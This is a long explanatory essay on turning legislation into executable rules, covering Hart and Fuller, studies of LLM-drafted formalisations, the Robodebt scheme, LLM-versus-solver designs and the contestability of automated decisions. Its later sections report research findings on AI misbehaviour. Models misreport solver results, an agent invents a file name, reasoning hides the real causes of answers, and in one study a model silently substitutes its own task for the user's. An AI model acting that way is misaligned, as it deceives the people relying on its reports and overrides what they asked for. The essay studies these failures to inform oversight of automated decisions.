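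Hart thought every legal system needs some rules that people can apply to themselves without asking an official, and some room for officials to decide later with the facts in front of them. The right balance depends on the subject. A firm rule against killing works well because the exceptions are few and fairly easy to describe. When lawmakers want companies to charge a "fair rate", they do better to state a vague standard and let a specialist body work out the details. On this view, open texture is a weaker objection to formalising an income limit than to formalising "good character".

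Hart's opponent Lon Fuller went further, arguing that the wording of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself (Schauer 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). His counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to put up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the ban on vehicles should apply to it. If Fuller is right, a formalisation can go wrong even in the core cases, because it contains the rule's words without its purpose.

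### A choice that people can see

Supporters of formalisation reply that officials have to make these choices anyway. A caseworker who decides that an accident policy does not pay "compensation" has interpreted the law, perhaps without noticing, and a colleague may decide the opposite. A programmer has to write the choice down, so anyone with access to the rules can read it and object.

In their *Submission* (2023) to an Australian public inquiry, the Australasian Society for Computers and Law and UNSW Allens Hub make a similar case. They draw on "Rules as Code", a movement to have governments publish laws in a form that machines can execute. They call for rules that the public can see and systems in which each decision can be traced to the legal provision behind it.

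A formalisation can also leave a question open. The school-admissions program s(LAW) returns a separate answer for each way of exercising a discretion, and the British nationality program listed "good character" as a condition of its answer. But someone first has to notice that a term is open. The reply also depends on a reader being able to tell from the rules which choices the programmer made, which is harder than it sounds.

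### Do experts write the same rules?

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) treats every formalisation as an interpretation. Only courts can say with authority what a provision means, and they do so only when it comes up in a dispute. The paper recounts an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into a logic of obligations and permissions. They did this first independently, then again after agreeing on a common list of terms.

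| Agreement between coders | Working alone | With a common list of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | about 3% | 26–53% |

Much of the coders' disagreement was about vocabulary, and offices could reduce it by publishing a standard list of terms. But even with a common list, the coders often wrote rules with different meanings.

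These figures do not show how much the differences would matter to anyone. Two sets of rules can divide up a provision differently and still decide every case alike. The differences matter to a decision subject mainly if the two versions would ever treat the same person differently.

### Finding the cases where two versions part

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, answer this question for formalisations written by language models. Offices have a strong incentive to use such models because, according to Horner and colleagues, an experienced coder encodes only four or five pages of law a day.

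Vernie and Grabmair chose ten provisions of EU law, including Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 5 of the AI Act. They compared the formalisations in five steps:

1. Nine language models each turned every provision into a tree. The root is a legal consequence, such as "the AI practice is prohibited", and the branches are conditions joined by "and" or "or", sometimes with a "not".
2. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, since each model had used its own wording.
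3. For each pair of trees, the most detailed conditions that both contained became a shared list of yes-or-no inputs.
4. A solver searched for every combination of inputs on which the two trees gave different answers. It reduced each one to the fewest facts that guarantee a disagreement.
5. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned a selection of these combinations into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

Their worked example is an invented provision on storing data. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if "(a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has asked for erasure". The text does not say whether (a) and (b) are alternatives or whether both must hold. Let b stand for the legal basis, p for the expired period and e for the request:

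Version A: keep = b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)

Version B: keep = b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". When there is a legal basis, the two versions compare as follows:

| Period expired? | Erasure requested? | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Delete | Keep |
| No | Yes | Delete | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |

The solver returns the two middle rows. In the story for the first row, a hospital's retention period for a patient's records ran out last month, but the patient has not asked for erasure. A lawyer can say what should happen to the records without reading any logic.

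### Half of the pairs disagreed

Nine versions of each of ten provisions make 360 pairs. Vernie and Grabmair set aside 56 pairs that had too few conditions in common. Such pairs nearly always came out as equivalent because there was little on which they could differ. Of the remaining 304 pairs, about half were equivalent and half gave different answers in at least one case. Some pairs differed in a single pattern of facts, and one differed in more than 58,000.

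Pairs of trees that shared almost all their conditions had about as many disagreements as pairs that shared far fewer (rank correlation 0.09). This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a formalisation by comparing it with the legal text clause by clause, which Sergot and colleagues saw as an advantage of logic programs. Even when two trees have the same layout and labels, a single "and" in place of an "or" can change who wins.

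The most striking disagreement was over Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, which prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as the shape of a face, to infer someone's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. It makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the test story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. The system was prohibited under four of the nine formalisations and allowed under four. The ninth did not include the point on which the others differed.

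The four that allowed it treated law enforcement as a separate exception. The other four also required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. Lawyers disagree about this sentence too. Vernie and Grabmair, who do not take a side, report that the European Commission's guidelines treat police use as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue for a narrower reading.

The doubt is about how the parts of the sentence fit together. No word in it is especially vague, so this is a different problem from open texture. The method cannot test vague words, because someone else has to decide whether the data were "lawfully acquired" and supply the answer as a yes-or-no input. The disagreements the solver found are therefore in addition to any that Hart would have predicted.

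Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A company that claims it negotiated a standard term individually has to prove it. One model turned this rule about proof into an extra condition that the consumer had to meet. As a result, a gym's €500 limit on liability for injuries was fair under that model's version of the law but unfair under two others.

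Under the same provision, a term drafted in advance always counts as not negotiated, but there can be other ways to show that a term was not negotiated. Two of the models wrongly treated advance drafting as the whole definition, and comparing their versions could not reveal the error because both contained it. Likewise, if nine models all left out the exception for injury compensation, the solver would report perfect agreement, and Ana would lose under every version.

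Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each provision, without the preamble, guidelines or case law that a lawyer would consult. They also could not measure how accurately the matches in the second step or the stories in the fifth step reflected the trees. The even split therefore describes these nine models under these conditions, not how often an office's own lawyers would disagree.

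### Testing machine drafts against human work

An independent standard can reveal a shared error. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had such a standard in the decision models of the Dutch government's planning portal, where people find out whether they need a permit for, say, a wind turbine. Experts had written these models by hand, and the government has published them with links to the relevant law. Graus asked the language model GPT-5.1 to write 95 of them again from the legal text, five times each.

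For 58 of the models, Graus could run the human and machine versions on the same inputs, in 13,080 test scenarios. The language model had some help in this comparison, since it was given the portal's questions and the possible outcomes in advance. Its versions still agreed with the official ones in only 51–53% of scenarios on average. The best of its five attempts agreed completely with the official version for 19 of the 58 models (33%), and in at least 90% of scenarios for 29.

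Again, a model's resemblance to the official one was a poor guide to whether it gave the same answers. A machine-written model for the information that operators must submit about wind-turbine noise had a structure close to the official one but gave the same answer in only 30% of scenarios, which is worse than random guessing. A model for alarm systems had two decision steps instead of nine, yet matched the official answers every time. The official version contained steps that passed information along without changing it.

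The averages probably understate how useful the drafts would be in practice, because Graus gave rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones. The human translations used as a standard can also be incomplete. Horner and colleagues had language models translate an Australian code on telephone customers' complaints into logic and compared the results with an expert's version. Some rules counted against the models as "extra" even though the code supported them. For example, the expert had left out a rule requiring a company to explain its priorities to a customer who asks for urgent treatment.

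*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes errors that lawyers found by reading a law's translation into logic. PROLEG is a legal reasoning language based on Prolog and a theory of Japanese civil law. It represents general rules, exceptions and the burden of proof separately. In the experiment, a customised ChatGPT-5 used a single fixed prompt to turn Article 6 of the GDPR, which sets out when organisations may process personal data, into if-then rules and a program. Lawyers and PROLEG specialists then reviewed both.

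In a demonstration, a bank wants to go on using a customer's data for marketing after the customer has withdrawn consent. The program concludes that this would be unlawful, and it draws a diagram that marks every condition as met or failed. The diagram is easy to follow, but the reviewers found several problems in the drafts of the rules:

- **A matter of degree became a yes-or-no test.** One rule said that consent is not "freely given" if a company makes a service depend on unnecessary consent. Under the GDPR this is a reason to doubt the consent, and it may be a strong or a weak one.
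- **A condition disappeared.** An organisation may process data before signing a contract if the person asked it to take some step. One rule left out the person's request.
- **New words appeared.** A rule about legal obligations mentioned an "EU legal mandate", a phrase that the relevant text does not contain.
- **A term became narrower.** The model limited "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, whereas the reviewers thought that private property could count.

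The rule on "freely given" consent is a clear case of what Hart warned against. The last item is more debatable. Recital 46 of the GDPR describes a vital interest as one "essential for the life" of a person, so the reviewers' correction is also an interpretation. Expert review replaces the model's reading with a lawyer's, which is an improvement mainly because a lawyer can give reasons and answer for them.

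All these experiments used models weaker than today's. Newer models will probably make fewer plain mistakes, such as dropping a condition. But they cannot resolve ambiguities that the drafters left in the law, so someone with legal authority still has to choose a reading.

### Robodebt

A wrong rule can do great harm even if it is short and clear. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the public inquiry described the scheme as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules. It did not use a learned model.

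The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Take a person's income for the year, as employers had reported it to the tax office.
2. Divide it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. Compare the result with the income that the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to disprove the difference.
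5. If the person does not, demand repayment.

The central formula was therefore:

assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

The system sometimes averaged over a shorter period that an employer had given, but it often used the whole year, even for people who had worked only part of it.

Ben, an invented recipient, earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights and then loses his job. He receives benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year and truthfully declares that he has no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

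| Each fortnight on benefits | By law | By averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's income | A$0 | A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × (A$500 − A$200) = A$350 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$150 |

Over 16 fortnights the supposed debt comes to A$2,400, and a 10% penalty makes it A$2,640. Ben owes nothing.

Averaging was unlawful because the Social Security Act 1991 based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The Act was meant to support people when they had little or no money, and an annual total does not show when that was. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded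 that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful.

The formula got the fortnightly income of someone like Ben wrong because it was designed to fit the department's annual figures, although the law required fortnightly ones. Open texture does not explain this failure, because "income in a fortnight" has a settled meaning in a case like his.

### Why a clear rule did not prevent the harm

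Division by 26 is an easy rule to understand, and lawyers saw the problem before the scheme began. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the inquiry's overview, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to the cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

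The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so the people who received them could not see the rule. Ben would have seen what was wrong if his notice had included the single line "we assumed that you earned A$500 in this fortnight because you earned A$13,000 in the year".

He would still have had to prove it. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details before claiming a debt. Robodebt treated the tax data as correct unless the recipient showed otherwise, and it covered periods up to about five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have expected the system to apply averages to most of the others. By 27 January 2017 it had applied them to 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online version of the scheme.

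Outsiders worked out the fault quickly. In December 2016, three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts. This supports the claim that explicit rules are easier to criticise. But the government defended the scheme for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and found in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four people but concluded that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that a second had misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal.

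In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped raising debts based only on averages that November, and in 2020 it decided to cancel the debts it had already raised that way. Because the rules were readable, critics had been able to make a good argument against the program, but they had no power to stop it.

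Besides averaging, the benefits agency used another doubtful formula until December 2020 to divide income between periods, as Anderson reports in *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*. When the lawfulness of this formula also came into question, the agency paused about 13,000 debt reviews to take legal advice.

### What a review would need

A review should start with who wrote each rule. The office should record the author, the provision the rule translates and why the author chose that reading over others. If the author could not settle what a term means, the program should require a caseworker to decide. Keeping such a record for Robodebt would have required officials to name a provision that allowed income averaging, and no provision did.

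One way to test a formalisation is to have two teams formalise the same provision separately, then use a solver to find the cases where their versions differ. Both teams may make the same mistake, so lawyers also need to write test cases from the statute and past rulings without looking at the program. A solver can also check requirements that apply to everyone, for example that a person who declares every fortnight's income correctly never owes a debt. A solver that handles arithmetic would have found a counterexample like Ben's case almost immediately.

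Legal approval has to come from someone the program's sponsors cannot overrule or bypass. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that any advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation go to the cabinet with the proposal, along with a statement of whether the government's central legal office has reviewed and agreed with that advice. It also recommends that the agency tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions. A formalisation likewise has to be checked against new rulings after its launch, because a ruling can immediately make one of its rules wrong.

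Finally, the office has to publish the rules. The inquiry recommended that departments make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, explain automated decisions in plain language on their websites, and give people a clear way to seek review. Services Australia says the government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

Office A should publish its application form as well as its program. The program's five lines translate Ana's rule correctly, including the exception for compensation, but the form never asks where an applicant's savings came from. An outside reader would find this fault only by comparing the program with the form.

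## Who should apply the rules, a language model or a solver?

An office could use a language model instead of a program like Office A's. The model would read the law and the applicant's file, decide the claim and write out its reasons. Alternatively, the office could use a language model only to draft the rules. People would then correct and approve the draft, and a solver would apply the approved rules to every case.

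Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared these two designs in *Confidently Wrong* and favoured the solver. All three are from Aethis, which makes the solver-based system in the comparison. Aethis is using the system in a UK immigration pilot, in which solicitors still make the decisions.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Their tests concentrate on rules whose exceptions have exceptions of their own, like the rule for Ana's benefit. One set uses an invented law on spacecraft crews:

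- A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

For the solver, this becomes a single formula:

meets the requirement = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

A means the person has the hours and the licence, B means they are 60 or over, C means they are flying an orbital mission, and D means they have at least 1,000 hours. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies, because D is true. In March 2026 the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this person every time.

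The benchmark has 225 scenarios: 99 on two requirements for British citizenship, 68 on spacecraft crews and 58 on an invented construction insurance policy. The strongest models made no mistakes on the citizenship scenarios they were given. On the spacecraft scenarios, Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right and rejected seven people who qualified. Simpson and colleagues ran those seven cases ten times each and never got a correct answer, so a majority vote over several runs would not have helped.

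They then told the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 people who did not qualify.

### Failures that disappeared

In April the team repeated many of the tests with the same prompt and the same model names.

| Model | Test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
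| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Insurance | 46 of 58 | 65 of 74 |

The April insurance test included 16 extra scenarios. Nobody had announced a new version of any of these models. The team could not retest another model, GPT-5.3, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Some of the smaller differences could be chance, but Opus 4.6 had failed the same seven cases 70 times in a row, so its improvement is hard to explain by chance. A difference in the test software could also be the cause. Simpson and colleagues had already found one error in the software, which cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and lowered its score on 11 insurance scenarios from 7 to 3. They also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 did worse when set to reason less, because they could not reproduce it.

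On 20 harder insurance scenarios written in April, the solver got every answer right, and so did GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting. The other language models tested missed one or two.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so these scores do not show how well a language model would apply such rules in December 2026. The more lasting problem is that an office could test a model in March and unknowingly use a different one in April. It could avoid this by using a solver with approved rules, or by running a fixed copy of a language model on its own computers, though Simpson and colleagues did not test the second option. But a good score for the fixed copy would cover only the tested cases, whereas a solver can check some properties of a rule for every possible applicant.

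### What the solver's perfect score means

The solver gave the expected answer in all 225 scenarios, but it could hardly have failed. The score measures agreement with rules that the team behind the solver had encoded, and the solver ran those same rules. For 56 of the citizenship scenarios, a program calculated the expected answers from the encoded formula.

An immigration solicitor on the team wrote the citizenship scenarios. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios and their expected answers, and no insurance specialist checked them. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their product guarantees only that it will correctly execute whatever rules it has. The benchmark also did not test whether a language model can draft those rules, and machine-written versions of the same law often disagree.

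Another test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks written by other researchers. These cases were in ordinary prose, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each one into facts, and the solver applied the rules to those facts.

| System | Correct answers out of 949 |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the solver | 900 (94.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (92.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (91.8%) |
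| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (62.7%) |

The fairest comparison is between Sonnet with and without the solver, which differ by three percentage points. GPT-5.4's low score comes mainly from the prompt. On one task, the model answered "yes" to almost everything, but its score rose from 83 to 143 out of 154 when the team removed the worked examples from the prompt. The system with the solver scored 150.

The solver helped most on rules with several conditions. In 47 cases about hearsay, the American rule restricting evidence of what people said outside court, Sonnet scored 45 with the solver and 35 without it. But the team had picked this task and two of the other eight because they suited the product, and had used all the test cases for those three while tuning the system. On the six tasks picked at random, the advantage over the two Claude models was not statistically significant. Most of those tasks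 require a single judgement, such as whether someone's request for legal help concerns health. This leaves almost nothing for the solver to compute, so the result depends on how well the language model reads the text.

### Tests by other researchers

Other researchers have also found that language models have difficulty with exceptions. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested models on 2,290 legal provisions in several languages. The models did much worse on nested exceptions than on simple rules, even after allowing for text length.

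Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested both designs on US tax law. In one arrangement, a language model read the law and the case and answered directly. In the other, it only translated the case into facts, and Prolog applied rules that people had written. The team then changed the figures in the rules and the cases, so that a model could not succeed by remembering published answers. These are some of the results for yes-or-no questions that require a calculation:

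| Model | Direct, original | Direct, changed | Prolog, original | Prolog, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 94% | 84% |

Memorisation probably explains part of the fall in the direct scores. In a separate quiz, Gemini 3 Pro could usually tell the original wording of a case from altered versions. The comparison slightly favours Prolog, because the team calculated the answers to the changed questions by running the same Prolog rules.

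Direct answers were better when no calculation was needed, for example on whether someone counts as a dependant. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% when answering directly and 80% when using Prolog. People had written the rules, so the extra errors most likely arose when the model translated the cases into facts.

A solver does not help much if the rules are poorly translated into logic. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic for the Z3 solver, with no lawyer to approve the result. For four of the five, the solver's answers were less accurate than the model's direct answers. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate with the solver (74.5%) than without it (63.1%). This supports having people approve a set of rules once, instead of letting a model write new logic for every case.

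The same experiment showed that a language model's account of its work can be misleading. Wang and colleagues also asked each model to report the answer it got by running the solver on its logic. The models often reported a definite answer when the real solver, given the same logic, found that nothing definite followed. The best model did this in 15.3% of cases and the worst in 52.5%, or 28.6% if unusable logic is left out. An office that says a solver decided a claim should therefore keep the solver's own output as evidence.

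### Does written reasoning show why a model decided?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that these steps do not explain an answer unless someone has checked that they are faithful. The steps are faithful only if, among other things, the answer depends on them and they include all of its important causes.

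Researchers often test this by asking a question with and without a suggested answer in the prompt. When the suggestion changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that such tests can exaggerate the problem, and both models are now old. Several newer commercial models show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, which makes the same test harder to interpret.

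Another 2025 experiment examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasons each time. In Ana's case, this would be like a model answering "yes" both to "Is she entitled to support?" and to "Should the office refuse her?", with a plausible argument for each. Models that reason at length before answering still did this, but less often.

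*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by changing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The team suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. They also gave another model three tools for reading a language model's internal activity, to see whether these would help it predict the effect of such changes. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone.

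An office could test a refusal in the same way. Suppose a language model refused Ana's claim and cited the exception for compensation in its reasons. The office could add to her file that the savings are compensation and run the claim 30 times. If the model kept refusing the claim, it would not be applying the exception, whatever reasons it gave.

A language model's written reasons can be useful even if they aren't faithful. Ana could read them, find a false statement and correct it. A lawyer could judge whether they justify the decision, as with a human official's written reasons. But unlike a solver's proof, they are not good evidence of the procedure actually applied, which the EU court requires an operator to describe.

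### Agents that act for a user

Unfaithful reasoning matters more when a language model acts as an agent, for example by filling in forms or sending messages for someone. The user may see only the result and a short account of how the agent reached it.

Karvonen and colleagues examined an agent that had to call another program but lacked the file it needed, so it invented a file name. Its instructions required it to respond with "NO other text". When the team removed that line, the agent reported that the file was missing. An agent filling in a benefits form for Ana could similarly make up an answer about her savings if its instructions left it no way to say it did not know.

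*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source text but replaced the user's task with one of their own. On one group of texts, 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning chains contained an argument that the source was misinformation, followed by an unfaithful output. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. Claude's reasoning looked responsible, and a reader without the original instruction could not tell that the model had departed from it.

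A useful record of an agent's work must therefore include its instructions, the documents it received, and every action it took with the result. Many developers rely on less. Barez and colleagues estimate that in 21.7% of 1,000 papers on chains of thought, the main claims depend on treating the written steps as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share was 14 of 37. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers.

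### Someone has to read the letter

A solver cannot read a letter or look at a photograph, so a person or a language model must first decide whether the evidence satisfies a rule's terms. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) presents a system for deciding whether a transaction can be undone under Dutch insolvency law. A programmer and lawyers can read its rules together, but the vague legal terms are true-or-false inputs. Language models supply these values, partly by comparing the case with earlier ones, so they make the most debatable judgements before the solver starts.

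Suppose that Office A adds a question about savings to its form, and Ana sends a letter from an insurance company. It says that the company has paid her €12,000 "in settlement of your claim". The claim was for a broken leg, but the letter does not say so. A language model reads it and records a payment for damaged property. The file and the rules now contain these lines:

```
savings(ana, 12000).
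source(ana, property_damage).
compensation(P) :- source(P, injury).
```

Because the recorded source is property damage, the solver cannot prove that the savings are compensation for an injury, and the office refuses her claim as before. A court could check the proof and find that every step follows from the rules and the file, but the refusal is wrong because the second line of the file is false. If that line were `source(ana, injury)`, the office would grant her claim under the same rules. The opposite mistake would produce an equally valid proof that someone with €12,000 from a damaged car is entitled to support.

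The printed proof would again include the line "no evidence that her savings are compensation", as it did when nobody had asked. Ana would reasonably object that she had sent the evidence. The explanation also needs to state that a language model read the insurer's letter as a payment for property damage, so that she can reply to that reading directly.

If a language model decided the whole claim, it could misread the letter in the same way, and its written reasons might not mention the letter at all. The solver-based design at least records the reading as a separate entry that someone can check. But a model that handles the whole claim might notice that the letter is unclear and ask Ana about it, and a model that only fills in facts can do the same if the office lets it answer "unclear".

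The solver must then handle an unclear fact properly. Prolog would treat it as false and refuse her. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, which for Ana would work like this:

- The claim succeeds if the rules and the file cannot all be true unless she is due support.
- The claim fails if they cannot all be true unless she is not due support.
- Otherwise, the case is undecided.

Ana's case is undecided because either result is possible while the source of her savings is unknown. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could then find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle the case and present them to a lawyer. For Ana, that set contains only one assumption, that her savings are compensation for an injury.

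An office cannot rely on the model to mark every doubtful reading as unclear. Small error rates also add up. If a claim depends on four facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all four right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), assuming the errors are independent. About one file in 13 would contain a mistake, although not every mistake would change the decision.

Comparing separate readings of the evidence can catch some of these errors. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system for criminal cases in which one language-model agent takes the prosecution's side and another takes the defence's. If they propose facts that cannot both be true, the solver identifies the conflict. At Office A, a similar check could compare the model's reading of the letter with Ana's statement that the money was for an injury. The solver would detect the conflict but could not determine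 which was right, so a caseworker would have to read the letter and probably call the insurer.

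## Do explanations help people contest wrong decisions?

If nobody at Office A notices the mistake in Ana's file, she could still get support in two ways. She could spend €2,000 of her savings and reapply, since both offices accept applicants like her who have €10,000 or less. Or she could show that the money is compensation for an injury, which means the refusal was wrong.

Advice to hold less in savings is recourse, because it helps Ana get a different decision in future. She would contest the decision she already has by showing where the savings came from. Recourse would cost her €2,000 that the law lets her keep, and it would not restore the support she missed in the meantime.

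Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse and contestation require different information. Recourse advice should concern things a person can change, such as savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they cannot easily change, such as race or age. A person seeking recourse also accepts the decision and trusts the advice, whereas a person contesting it suspects an error that the decision-maker may prefer to hide.

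### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the decision maker's own principles. A bank, for example, wants to lend only to people who will repay. Let y be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not. The bank cannot observe y when it decides, so the framework distinguishes three decisions:

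- The normatively correct decision is d* = y. The bank lends to exactly those who would repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to lend if p(x) > τ. Here x is the applicant's true data, p(x) is the actual probability that someone with those data repays, and τ is the threshold the bank has chosen.
- The actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data in the file.

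An applicant can contest a loan decision on normative grounds if it differs from the one they should have received, given whether they would repay. They can contest it on epistemic grounds if it differs from the one supported by the probability that people with their record repay. If 60% of people with a certain record repay and the bank requires at least 80%, refusing them all is epistemically correct but normatively wrong for the 60% who would have repaid.

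These definitions take the bank's aims and threshold as given. An applicant might also argue that the threshold is unfair or that the data reflect past discrimination, but Freiesleben and colleagues treat those as separate, ethical grounds for a challenge.

In Ana's benefits case, y is whether the law entitles her to support. An official can establish that now, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. A benefits office therefore has less excuse for accepting a probable answer.

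### Errors somewhere nearby

Some legal scholars argue that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, a loan applicant would reasonably suspect a fault if the explanation showed that asking for a larger loan would have improved their chances. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, even when common sense is right, such a conflict proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's data, so the decision may still be correct.

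They tested this for counterfactuals, anchors (if-then rules) and a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many small changes to a person's data, records the model's scores and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores. Each input's weight shows whether increasing that input raises or lowers the score for people with similar data.

The counterexamples share one simple setup. In the loan case, each applicant has a single value x between 0 and 1, which is their true probability of repayment. The bank lends if its estimate of that probability is above 0.5. But its model estimates 2x for applicants with x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so the bank accepts only those with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

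| Explanation | Common sense | The error | The person's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: an applicant at 0.20 would get the loan at 0.26 | Very similar people should get the same decision | The bank would accept someone at 0.26 | Refusal at 0.20 is correct |
| LIME: near 0.60, a higher x lowers the score | A higher x should help | The estimate at 0.60 is 0.8 instead of 0.6 | Acceptance at 0.60 is correct |
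| Anchor: the bank accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 | Nobody below 0.5 should get a loan | The bank would accept someone at 0.49 | Acceptance at 0.55 is correct |

The applicant at 0.20 has found a real fault, but the bank would have to refuse the person at 0.26 as well to correct it.

Models trained on real data can behave just as oddly. Freiesleben and colleagues fitted a large decision tree to German credit records. It rejected one applicant for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. The tree was right in 68% of test cases, slightly worse than approving everyone would have been, since 70% of the people in the data were good risks. The applicant has good reason to distrust the model but no evidence that they would have repaid.

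How much this matters depends on whether the applicant wants to start a review or overturn the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish the strength of evidence needed for each. If an applicant was refused but would have been approved had they asked for slightly more money, that should be enough to start a review, even though it can't settle one. Freiesleben and colleagues are right about overturning decisions, but an applicant needs less evidence to make a first complaint.

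### Three kinds of evidence for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision.

**Conflicting models.** Because of the Rashomon effect, a developer could usually have ended up with a different model that had an equal claim to be right. When such models disagree about a person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues measure it like this:

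θ = min(share of models that accept, share of models that refuse)

If 70 of 100 models refuse an applicant and 30 accept, θ is 0.3. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong about this applicant, and if acceptance is correct, 70% are. A model drawn at random is therefore wrong with probability at least 0.3.

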